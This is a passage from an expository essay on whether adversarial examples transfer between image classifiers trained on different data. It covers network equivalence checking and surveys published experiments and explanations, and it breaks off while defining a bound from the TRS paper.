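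F₁ and F₃ have full transfer in only one direction, but even full transfer in both directions does not imply equivalence. Let F₄ be F₁ with an extra mistake at 1, and let F₅ be F₄ with a further mistake at 0. The adversarial examples of F₄ move from 0 to 1, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Those of F₅ move from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Both classifiers output B at 1 and at 4, so every example transfers with the same label, 3 of 3 from F₄ to F₅ and 2 of 2 from F₅ to F₄. However, the classifiers disagree at 0. F₅'s error there is not an adversarial example, because the only input one step from 0 is 1, which F₅ also mislabels.

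Image classifiers can behave like F₁ and F₂. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) considers the hypothesis that if two models have low error on a task but are easy to fool, adversarial examples will transfer between them. It gives a counterexample, a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. This dataset was built for the purpose, so the result doesn't mean that such failures are common, but it does rule out any general proof of transfer from accuracy and vulnerability alone.

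### Disagreement on ordinary images

The main objection to using equivalence in this way is that separately trained networks are almost certainly not equivalent. Running both networks on a test set can show this without a solver. If their top predictions differ on a single image, they are not top-1 equivalent on any domain that contains it.

Sometimes accuracy alone is enough to show that two networks are not equivalent. If one network makes 150 errors on a test set and the other makes 160, the second gets at least ten images wrong that the first gets right. Equal accuracy doesn't show that they are equivalent, though. The binarized network that Narodytska and colleagues trained on MNIST was 95.7% accurate, which would be 430 errors on the standard test set of 10,000 images. An equivalent network would have to get the same 430 images wrong and give each one the same wrong label. Nothing in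 ordinary training on other data pushes a network towards matching those errors.

For their 2021 experiments on equivalence checking, Teuber and colleagues used variants of student-teacher training, in which one network learns to imitate another. Even with this deliberate imitation, they aimed only for networks that were likely to be equivalent in some parts of the input space.

I think the objection succeeds against equivalence over all images, or over any domain that includes the ordinary test images. It doesn't count against transfer, because the adversarial example of F₁ still transfers to F₃ even though the two networks also disagree on an ordinary input. The objection removes one way of proving transfer, but leaves open whether a weaker form of equivalence can replace it.

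### Restricting the domain

One reply is to exclude the problematic images by shrinking the domain to small boxes around images that both networks label correctly, much like the regions Albarghouthi proposed. The domain can shrink this way because transfer only concerns inputs close to images that the source labels correctly.

The converse that failed for F₄ and F₅ is true inside one such box. Suppose F and G both label x correctly. Then they are top-1 equivalent on the box of radius ε around x exactly when every adversarial example of either network in that box transfers to the other with the same label. The proof above shows that equivalence implies transfer. For the other direction, assume that every such example transfers with the same label, and take any point in the box. If either network mislabels the point, both give it the same wrong label by assumption, and otherwise both give it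 the correct label ℓ, so the networks agree on the whole box.

A local equivalence check is therefore not an indirect way to study transfer. It asks directly whether same-label transfer is complete in both directions. This is a demanding question, and there are two ways to pass:

- Both networks are robust throughout the box. They agree because both always output ℓ, and there are no adversarial examples to transfer.
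- At least one network changes its label somewhere in the box. The other must then change its label at exactly the same points, and to the same class.

For the edge detectors with constants 0.05 and 0.08, the check passes uninformatively on a box of radius 0.005 around (0.6, 0.5), because the brightness difference stays between 0.09 and 0.11, above both constants. At radius 0.03 the check fails, because the detectors switch labels at different points. I expect most boxes to give one of these two results for separately trained networks, since their decision boundaries are very unlikely to match exactly.

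The domain can also exclude inputs on which a network has low confidence, as in the confidence-based equivalence that Teuber and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose the target must give the same label as the source wherever the source's confidence is at least 90%. Then every adversarial example that the source mislabels with at least 90% confidence transfers to the target with the same wrong label. Those it mislabels with less confidence may or may not transfer.

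This would cover many real attacks, judging by the high confidence that Goodfellow and his co-authors measured on adversarial digits. But the guarantee fails if the source is confident about even one ordinary image in the domain that the target labels differently. It also relies on the source's confidence, which may be a poor guide to how often the source is right. Teuber and his co-authors leave that weakness to research on calibration, which tries to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

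### Allowing a tolerance

As derived in the previous section, two networks that are tolerance equivalent for δ in the maximum norm give the same label wherever one of them has a margin above 2δ. An adversarial example therefore transfers to the target network with the same wrong label if the source network's margin on the perturbed image is above 2δ.

Ordinary transfer requires slightly less, because the target only has to score some label above the true label ℓ. This is guaranteed when the source scores its wrong label more than 2δ above ℓ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the source scores the wrong label m at 0.50, another wrong label at 0.48 and ℓ at 0.02. The example must transfer, because m leads ℓ by 0.48, far more than 2δ = 0.10. But m leads the other wrong label by only 0.02, so the target may rank that label first.

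The guarantee disappears just past the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero, and making the networks more alike doesn't fix this. For example, two edge detectors with constants 0.050 and 0.051 have scores that never differ by more than 0.001. The smallest perturbation of (0.6, 0.5) that fools the 0.051 detector gives (0.5755, 0.5245), whose values differ by exactly 0.051. The 0.050 detector still finds the edge, so the example fails to transfer. The smallest perturbation that fools the 0.050 detector gives (0.575, 0.525), which fools both. For this picture, an attack that always stops at the boundary therefore has a transfer rate of 1 from the 0.050 detector to the 0.051 detector and 0 in the other direction. The same would happen with constants 0.050 and 0.050001.

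*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* found that different models learn boundaries that lie close together, and concluded that a perturbation is likely to transfer if it pushes an input far enough over one model's boundary. The 2δ result gives a similar condition, but it guarantees transfer and is stated in terms of scores instead of distances.

The guarantee may not apply to separately trained networks, because ordinary disagreements also affect the tolerance. Margins cannot exceed 1 after softmax, so a tolerance of 0.5 or more guarantees nothing. If one network gives a test image a 90% score for "cat" and the other gives it 10%, their outputs differ by 0.8. A single image like this in the domain makes the tolerance too large to guarantee that any adversarial example transfers, however confident the source network is. This reply therefore works only if the domain is restricted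 to exclude such images.

### Learning from the counterexamples

Another reply is to accept that the equivalence check will fail and look at the inputs on which it fails. To test equivalence, Narodytska and her co-authors ask a solver for a valid image on which the two networks' labels differ, and call any such image a "witness". Whether a witness is evidence about transfer depends on where it lies. If the solver searches the whole input space, the witness may well be an image of noise, which has no true label and isn't near any image that has one.

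The table shows what each witness means when it lies inside a box around a correctly labelled x. In the table, m and n are two different wrong labels.

| F(x + τ) | G(x + τ) | Do the networks agree? | What it means for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | ℓ | Yes | Neither network is wrong |
| m | ℓ | No | An adversarial example of F that does not transfer to G |
| ℓ | m | No | An adversarial example of G that does not transfer to F |
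| m | n | No | Transfer with different wrong labels |
| m | m | Yes | Same-label transfer |

A solver that searches for disagreement can return a case from any of the three "No" rows. An input that F labels m and G labels ℓ disproves full transfer from F to G at this image and radius. An input that the networks give two different wrong labels proves shared failure, even though the networks count as not equivalent there.

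The search can never return an adversarial example that transfers with the same label, because the networks agree on it. This seriously limits its use for finding shared adversarial examples. The simplest remedy is to search instead for a perturbation on which both networks' labels differ from ℓ, whether or not they differ from each other.

The witnesses also do not give a transfer rate, because a solver returns whichever solution it reaches first, and that depends on the encoding and the search strategy. Ten witnesses from ten runs are therefore not a random sample of the adversarial examples in the box, and they leave out all cases of same-label transfer.

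### Why researchers check equivalence

The early papers on equivalence checking were not about transfer. Narodytska and her co-authors motivate it with altered copies of a network and reordered preprocessing, neither of which involves separately trained networks. Their paper defines adversarial robustness and equivalence almost side by side, but it doesn't connect them through transfer, and its experiments test only robustness. *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* again cites certifying an altered network as an important use of equivalence.

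Leofante and colleagues wanted to show that a small network could replace a large one, to save memory and energy. In 2018 they knew of only one paper on equivalence, by Narodytska and her co-authors, and called the subject "mostly uncharted". *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, covers robustness, fairness, monotonicity and several other properties, but neither equivalence between two networks nor transfer. Some of these properties compare two runs of the same network, such as its outputs for two loan applicants with different incomes.

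By 2024, the reasons for studying network equivalence had broadened, but they still did not include the transfer of adversarial examples. Teuber and colleagues list the known applications as retraining, pruning (removing parts of a network), student-teacher training, sensitivity to preprocessing and constructing quantized networks.

Some verification papers discuss transfer. Huang and colleagues note that a network can misclassify another network's adversarial example even if the two have different architectures and training data. They present this as one reason adversarial examples are a safety concern, and respond by verifying the decisions of a single network.

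Eleftheriadis and colleagues come closest to linking the two subjects. Their reasons for replacing a network with an equivalent one include security updates, such as a new version that has to withstand adversarial examples. But if the new version were top-1 equivalent to the old one on a domain that includes the perturbed images, every adversarial example of the old version would still work, as proved above. The domain or the equivalence criterion therefore has to allow the two versions to disagree on those examples while agreeing on ordinary images.

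None of these works proposes using an equivalence check to determine whether adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data. The link between equivalence and transfer follows from the definitions, but the methods were designed for networks that are much more alike than two separately trained ones.

Attackers have long used a looser version of the same idea. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes an attack by Papernot and colleagues in which the attacker trains a substitute network to mimic the target, makes adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target. The transfer rate improves as the substitute learns the target's decision boundary more accurately, whereas an attacker who trains a network on separate data has to rely partly on luck. The substitute only has to be close enough to the target where the adversarial examples lie, so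 the attack doesn't require proof that the two networks are equivalent.

Equivalence is a realistic goal for altered copies of a network. Suppose a company proves that the compressed network in its phone app is top-1 equivalent to the large one on its servers. Within the domain of that proof, any robustness proof for the large network also holds for the compressed one. But anyone who extracts the compressed network from the app can use it to attack the large one, because every adversarial example they find in that domain will work on both.

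## How often adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data

Separately trained networks are almost never equivalent, so researchers usually study transfer by making adversarial examples for one network and trying them on another. In most of these tests, both networks learned from the same images. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...?* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues criticise this practice, which they suspect has made estimates of transfer too optimistic, since a real attacker may not have the target's training data.

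Four experiments from 2013 to 2021 varied the training data. They used image networks of that period, so the transfer rates they measured are not estimates for current systems. The rates also don't carry over to language models, which take text as input.

Isolating the effect of the data would require two targets for each source. Both would have the source's architecture and a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. One target would be trained on the source's training images and the other on different images. The difference between their transfer rates would be the effect of the data. None of the four experiments includes this pair, so we have to infer the effect from other comparisons.

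### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbation that fools a network would be an accident of one training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained three small networks:

- A has two hidden layers of 100 units each and learned from the first half.
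- B has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units and also learned from the first half.
- C has the same architecture as A and learned from the second half.

All three made no errors on their own half, between 2.3% and 2.5% on the other half, and about 2% on the test set.

The attack looks for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the true minimum is hard, so the attack uses an optimiser that finds an approximate one. The size of a perturbation here is the root mean square change per pixel, which is never larger than the largest change to any one pixel (the maximum norm). The perturbations that fooled a network on every test image had an average size of about 0.06.

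They then gave each network's adversarial examples to the other two. They repeated the test with every perturbation enlarged to 0.1 in the same direction, and with random noise of both sizes. The table gives the percentage of images that each network mislabelled.

| Perturbation | Size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
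| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

A and C give the most direct evidence because they have the same architecture but different training data. At the smaller perturbation size, A's adversarial examples fooled C 5.9% of the time, and C's fooled A 8.2% of the time. These percentages include images that the target network misclassifies without any perturbation. C misclassified 2.4% of images with noise of about the same size, so transfer from A accounts for only about 3.5 percentage points, or 350 of the 10,000 test images.

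With larger perturbations, the transfer rate from A to C rose to 43%, and the rate from C to A rose to 27%. Errors from noise stayed below 3%, so ordinary mistakes can explain very little of either figure.

The rate between A and C is 43% in one direction and 27% in the other, even though the two networks have the same architecture, the same number of training images and almost the same test error. With only one network per condition, we can't tell how much these rates would change if someone trained all three again, so I would treat them as rough estimates.

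Another of their experiments, in which all the models learned from the same data, shows why error rates on adversarial examples should be compared with error rates on the unaltered images. A deliberately crude linear classifier mislabelled 22.7% of the adversarial examples made for another linear classifier, but it had already mislabelled 21.2% of the same images before they were altered.

### Five subsets and a larger perturbation

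Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, divided MNIST more finely and used more kinds of model. They split 50,000 training images into five disjoint subsets of 10,000. On each subset they trained a convolutional neural network (which scans the image with small filters), a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each of the 25 models, they made 10,000 adversarial examples from test images and tried them on the other four models of the same kind.

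The neural networks were attacked using the fast gradient sign method with a radius of 0.3, chosen so that nearly every example fooled the network it was made for. The transfer rate was at least 49% for every pair of neural networks trained on different subsets, and above 94% for logistic regression. This fits an illustration in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, where two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s learn similar weights. The other three kinds of model were more resistant to transfer.

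The experiment has no random-noise control, and a radius of 0.3 is large. However, Szegedy and colleagues tested noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on two of their networks with hidden layers, and it produced error rates of only 5% and 4.3%. Those networks had a different architecture and more training data, so the comparison is loose, but it makes noise an unlikely explanation for the 49% rate.

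Papernot and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about which examples they count. Under their formal definition, an example counts only if the perturbation changes the target's label, but their reported rates include every example the target mislabels, even if it had already mislabeled the original image. The difference is small for accurate models.

The abstract of the same paper gives even higher figures, with error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. These figures don't measure transfer between independently trained models, because the attacker used a substitute model trained on the target's outputs for 800 queries.

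### Overlapping and disjoint training sets for object detectors

The training sets in the MNIST experiments were disjoint. Published networks often have overlapping training sets, and the overlap can be easy to miss. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports results for both disjoint and overlapping training sets.

An object detector proposes many boxes in a photograph and decides what, if anything, each box contains. The attack assigns a random wrong label to each box that matches an object. It then changes the image in up to 150 steps, raising the scores of the wrong labels and lowering those of the right ones. The perturbations have a root mean square size of about 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twenty times smaller than those of Szegedy and colleagues.

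They measured the damage by mean average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds the objects of each class and falls when it makes false detections. The detectors in the next table all have the same architecture, built on an image network called ZFNet, but they were trained on different sets of photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard labelled collection. The last two columns give the target's mean average precision, in percent, before and after the attack.

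| Source learned from | Target learned from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2012 | 2007 | 58.70 | 13.14 |
| 2007 | 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| 2012 validation set | 2007 | 58.70 | 30.41 |
| 2007 | 2012 validation set | 56.03 | 25.40 |

The sharpest fall, from 58.70% to 13.14%, comes from a source network whose training set includes all of the target's, so it isn't evidence about networks trained on separate data. The evidence on separate data is in the last two rows, which Xie and colleagues report in a footnote and describe as supporting similar conclusions.

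Attacks transferred substantially from both source networks, but the amount differed a good deal. An attack made directly on the 2007 detector lowered its score to 3.61%, a loss of 55.1 points. Attacks made on the source network that shared its training photographs caused 83% of that loss, and attacks made on the one that shared none of them caused 51%. We can't attribute the whole difference to overlap, because the first source network was trained on both years and so also had more photographs.

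The amount of transfer also varies with the architecture. Detectors built on VGG, a deeper image network, gave weaker transfer between the same two overlapping training sets. Adversarial examples made on the detector trained on the larger set reduced the score of the detector trained on the smaller set from 69.14% to 31.84%, which is 59% of the drop caused by attacking that detector directly.

As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps the sizes of the changes but destroys their pattern. When the perturbation made for the 2007 detector was shuffled, it lowered that detector's score only from 58.70% to 58.33%, so the original perturbation's damage comes from the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

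These drops are in mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false detections and wrong labels across a whole test set, so they are not transfer rates. A drop of 28 points does not mean that 28% of adversarial examples transferred. The drops can be compared with each other but not with the MNIST percentages.

### Networks with no class in common

Two halves of MNIST differ only slightly, because both contain the same ten digits from the same collection. Inkawhich and colleagues tested transfer between source and target networks whose training data had no classes in common.

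They combined classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 30 broad classes of five each. They trained the source networks on 15 of these broad classes and the target networks on the other 15. In the easier of two tests, the two groups contained related classes, such as different types of dog. In the harder test, the source's group contained all the dogs, while the target's contained all the cats and most of the vehicles.

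Equivalence has no useful meaning when the source and target networks have no classes in common, because their labels disagree on every image. Comparing their class scores is pointless too. Both networks have 15 scores, but the third might stand for "lizard" in one and "snake" in the other.

The usual definition of an adversarial example also needs adjusting. The attack starts from an image in one of the target's classes, for which the source has no correct label, so the perturbed image can't strictly be an adversarial example of the source. Transfer here refers to the perturbation, which the attacker computes on the source. It counts as a success if the target labels the original image correctly but mislabels the perturbed one.

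An attacker who wants the target network to assign a particular wrong label needs a stand-in for that label among the source network's classes. Inkawhich and colleagues found stand-ins by running images from the source's classes through the target and recording the labels it assigned. If the target often labels lizards as snakes, an attacker can aim for "snake" by pushing the image towards "lizard" on the source. They tested only the most promising pairs of classes, so the rates below are not averages over all possible pairs.

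Each perturbation was computed on two source networks together, with a maximum-norm radius of 16/255 (about 0.063), and tested on six target architectures. One attack used the source networks' output scores, and the other used the values in their intermediate layers. The table shows the range of average results across the combinations tested.

| Test | Attack on | Target gave any wrong label | Target gave the chosen label |
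|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Output scores | 24.5–31.6% | 1.1–13.8% |
| Easier | Intermediate layers | 42.5–75.8% | 2.1–69.2% |
| Harder | Output scores | 24.3–29.5% | 1.5–8.9% |
| Harder | Intermediate layers | 43.8–60.8% | 5.6–44.8% |

Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks trained on different images to recognise different classes. Transfer was weaker when the two groups of classes had less in common, at least for the stronger attack. The main results include no random-noise baseline, so the rates near 25% are harder to interpret than those near 75%.

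An attack that often fools the target networks can still rarely make them output the chosen label. When the chosen label was "large vehicle" and the stand-in was "small vehicle", the stronger attack fooled the targets 75.8% of the time and produced the chosen label 65.3% of the time. With "boat" as the stand-in, it fooled them 59.9% of the time but produced the chosen label only 2.1% of the time. Success also depended on the starting image. With "lizard" as the stand-in for "snake", attacks succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures.

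They also attacked networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes such as barns and bookshops, using source networks trained on ImageNet. The stronger attack caused errors between 75.6% and 94.8% of the time. The target has 365 classes instead of 15, many of them similar, so a perturbation has many more nearby wrong labels to push an image into. The high error rates therefore don't necessarily mean that these networks have more in common.

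### Separating the data from everything else

These experiments changed more than the training data, and the transfer rates depend heavily on what else changed. Two of them also tested different architectures trained on the same data, so we can compare changing the architecture with changing the data. Each cell in the table gives the results for both directions of transfer, and the row for Xie and colleagues uses their strictly disjoint training sets.

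| Experiment | Same data, different architecture | Different data, same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, size about 0.06 | 26.2% and 6.25% errors | 5.9% and 8.2% errors |
| Szegedy and colleagues, size 0.1 | 98% and 96% errors | 43% and 27% errors |
| Xie and colleagues | 3.1 and 2.3 points lost | 30.6 and 28.3 points lost |

At the larger perturbation size, changing the training data reduced transfer between the MNIST networks far more than changing the architecture did. The opposite was true of the object detectors, where changing the architecture nearly eliminated transfer but changing the training data left much of it intact.

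The most likely explanation is that the architectures differ much less in the MNIST experiment. Networks A and B are the same kind of network with different numbers of units, whereas ZFNet and VGG differ in depth and in the filters they use. Whether data or architecture matters more therefore depends on how much each is changed.

In a separate experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images and tested each model on adversarial examples made for the others. The neural network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, depending on which model they were made for. These rates are all below 49%, the lowest transfer rate between neural networks trained on disjoint subsets. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used slightly different radii (0.25 and 0.3) and different amounts of training data. But it suggests that switching to a different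 kind of model can reduce transfer more than switching to different images.

The effect of the random seed is harder to isolate because no experiment varied the seed alone, but the MNIST networks allow an indirect check. A and B have layers of different sizes, so they can't have started from the same weights, yet the enlarged adversarial examples transferred between them at 96% and 98%. Different starting weights and a different architecture together lowered the transfer rate by at most four points for this pair, so most of the fall to 43% and 27% probably came from the data. This reasoning doesn't hold at the smaller size, where the rates between A and B were already low and very uneven.

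The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that transfer is inconsistent even between networks of the same architecture if their hyperparameters differ. Hyperparameters are settings the designer chooses before training, such as how fast the weights change. An experiment on the effect of training data should therefore keep them fixed, and a careful one would repeat each condition with several random seeds.

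Attack strength affects transfer at least as much as any other factor discussed here. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the rate from A to C about sevenfold, with no change to either network. The attack method can matter as much as the perturbation size. Inkawhich and colleagues used "small vehicle" as a stand-in for "large vehicle" and got 26.3% errors from the attack on the output scores and 75.8% from the attack on intermediate layers, at the same radius. The stronger attack's rate varied less across the six target architectures, from 65.7% to 87.1%.

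The 2013 attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, while the 2016 attack changed pixels by up to 0.3. The difference between 5.9% in 2013 and 49% in 2016 therefore doesn't show that smaller training subsets or convolutional networks lead to more transfer.

### Fragile images

Some images are easy to attack on many networks, but this property is different from transfer and is not evidence of it.

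In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimated the critical ε of 12 MNIST classifiers for individual images. The critical ε is the largest perturbation radius at which a network provably keeps the correct label. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network already mislabelled. The candidate radii were the 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Instead of checking them all, they repeatedly narrowed the range, using a verifier to decide whether an adversarial example existed at each radius they checked.

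They then ranked the images by critical ε for each network and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the images are in the same order for both networks, and 0 means that the two orders have no overall tendency to agree or disagree. The average over all pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, but pairs varied widely. On training images, two networks of similar design had a correlation of 0.82, while another pair had a correlation of only 0.18. Images that are easy to attack on one network therefore tend to be easy to attack on others, though this tendency is weak for some pairs.

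The study trained all 12 networks on the same data, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the data. Bosman and colleagues infer from the lower correlation on test images that training tends to give networks similar robustness on the images they were all trained on. If so, networks trained on disjoint sets might differ more in which images are fragile, since no image would be a training image for both, but this is a guess that would need testing.

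A shared ranking doesn't imply transfer, because the critical ε measures the distance to the nearest error but not its direction. Suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness 0.50 and the correct label is "medium". One network labels it "dark" if the brightness falls below 0.47, and the other labels it "bright" if the brightness rises above 0.53. Both have a critical ε of about 0.03, but no brightness causes both to misclassify the image. If the same were true of other images at other distances, the rank correlation would be 1 and the transfer rate would be 0.

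An adversarial example can also transfer between networks that have different critical values at the original picture. The edge detectors with constants 0.05 and 0.08 have different critical values at the picture (0.6, 0.5), but (0.57, 0.53) fools both.

Bosman and colleagues found that the adversarial examples for a given image differed between networks, as did the wrong labels the networks gave them. This doesn't show that transfer fails, because a verifier returns only one of possibly very many adversarial examples. Measuring transfer would require running each network's adversarial examples through the other eleven. Bosman and colleagues similarly describe their analysis as orthogonal to the transfer results of Papernot and colleagues.

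An adversarial example can't transfer if its perturbation is smaller than the target network's critical ε at that image, because the target provably labels everything within that radius correctly. So when two networks have different critical values at an image, the smallest adversarial example for the network with the lower value fails on the other.

This helps to explain why the smallest perturbations transferred so rarely in 2013. Across the 12 networks, the average critical ε on test images was between 0.027 and 0.068, well below the radius of 0.3 that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016. They attacked different networks, but if those were similar, most of their perturbations were several times larger than needed to fool the source network.

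## Why networks trained on different data share adversarial examples

Random noise of the same size rarely fools a network, so an adversarial example that fools two networks must exploit something they have in common, even if their training sets share no images. Researchers have looked for this common factor in the features of the data, the positions of the networks' decision boundaries and the gradients of their losses. These explanations overlap, because networks that rely on the same features tend to have similar boundaries and gradients, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the training data change.

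### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns in the images themselves. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. A useful feature is non-robust if that average turns negative once an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image.

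For example, a faint texture might score +0.1 on every dog and −0.1 on every cat. A classifier that used the sign of this score would label every ordinary picture correctly, but a small perturbation that shifted the score by 0.2 could make it mislabel any of them. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, whether it is the shape of a dog's ears or a texture that people can't see.

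To test whether networks use such features, they built a training set in which the non-robust features were the main guide to the right answer. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a label t and perturb the image slightly so that the network outputs t.
3. Save the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, it looks like a mislabelled picture.
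4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version they chose t at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that maps each class to a specific other class. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the ordinary test set.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
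|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the stricter test. Suppose it relabels birds as "cat" and cats as "deer". In training, a visible cat always has the label "deer", so a network that relies on shape will call an ordinary cat a deer. To label that cat correctly, a network must have learned the faint patterns that the attack added to the pictures of birds.

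In the random version, the network can also learn from robust features, because a small perturbation can strengthen them slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree but note that the fixed rule avoids this problem, because the robust features then predict the wrong label.

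If fragile features are properties of the distribution the images come from, networks trained on two independent samples from it should learn similar features, and adversarial examples should transfer between them. The transfer between networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST fits this prediction. Transfer should be weaker when the two distributions share fewer useful features, which fits the finding by Inkawhich and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer less well between less closely related groups of classes.

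The relabelling experiment doesn't test this prediction directly, because the second network learns from altered copies of the first network's images. In an experiment that comes closer to testing transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-rule training set made with a ResNet-50, a common deep image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from this set. But this experiment also varied the architecture while keeping the underlying images the same.

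### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A second explanation is geometric. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measures how far an image must move in a given direction before a network's label for it changes. The gap between two networks' decision boundaries in that direction is the difference between their distances.

For a pair of neural networks trained on MNIST, the average Euclidean distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the source's and target's boundaries was 0.32. The experiment used perturbations of length 5, which go far beyond both boundaries. When the target had been trained to resist adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63, still too little to prevent transfer. The gaps were also small in random directions and in directions towards images of other classes, but they were much larger when the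 source was a support vector machine.

A distance of 1.64 spread over 784 pixels is a root mean square change of 0.059 per pixel, about the size of the smallest perturbations in the disjoint-halves experiment. Adding the gap raises the change to 0.07 per pixel, which fits the much higher transfer rates of the enlarged perturbations in that experiment.

An attacker also has many directions to choose from. Suppose a perturbation can fool the network with only a fraction α of the effect of the best perturbation of the same length. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can have enough effect, because their squared cosines with the gradient sum to at most 1. For α = 0.15, that is up to 44 directions.

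For two fully connected networks, the paper found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source network, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the source's directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, it found 15 directions that fooled the source, only 2 of which also fooled the target. Two networks' adversarial regions are more likely to overlap when those regions are larger.

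The paper describes no split of the training data in these experiments, but one of its attacks suggests that adversarial examples would still transfer if the data were split. The attack uses no network. It computes the average image of the 3s and of the 7s, then shifts every digit towards the other class's average. With a shift of length 4, accuracy at telling 3s from 7s fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model and from 99.3% to 43% for a neural network. A convolutional network still scored 76%. Two large samples of the same digits have nearly the same averages, so an attacker could compute almost the same perturbation from either.

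Ordinary gradient attacks of length 4 also transferred between the linear and quadratic models at a rate above 60%. The data were then altered to prevent this transfer. Pixels could now take negative values, and two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can multiply two pixels, but a linear model can only add weighted pixel values, and no weighted sum separates the two sign patterns.

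Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. So even training on identical images doesn't guarantee transfer if two kinds of model learn different features from them.

### Aligned gradients and smooth networks

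Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a condition for transfer from the gradients of the two losses. Let g₁ be the gradient of the source's loss at an image and g₂ the gradient of the target's loss. If both losses are roughly linear nearby, the best attack on the source is a step of Euclidean length ε along g₁. The step raises the target's loss by about

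ε · ‖g₂‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. An attacker with full access to the target could step along g₂ and raise its loss by ε · ‖g₂‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the damage that survives transfer. For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the transferred attack does 60% as much damage as a direct one.

A higher loss doesn't always change the label. The edge detectors with constants 0.05 and 0.08 have gradients that point the same way, but only the second misclassifies (0.59, 0.51).

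They also ask how much the source's loss at a given point would vary if someone retrained the source on fresh samples from the same distribution. If the variance is large, an attack may exploit a peak in the loss that exists only for one training set. This explanation predicts that changing the training data will do most harm to transfer when the source is a complex, weakly regularised model. (Regularisation penalises complexity during training.)

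In an MNIST experiment using only 8s and 9s, researchers trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images, and repeated the experiment ten times with new splits. They concluded that attacks transfer better when the source's gradients align with the target's, and that simpler models with more stable losses usually make better sources. Because each pair of models used separate data, the experiment gives direct evidence about what helps attacks transfer between models trained on different data. It doesn't show how much transfer would increase if the models shared their data.

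*TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. For a targeted attack, the upper bound is

P ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (L₀ − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

The terms are:

- P: the probability that both networks label the original image correctly and both give the perturbed image the attacker's chosen label.
- L₁ and L₂: the two networks' average losses on ordinary images.
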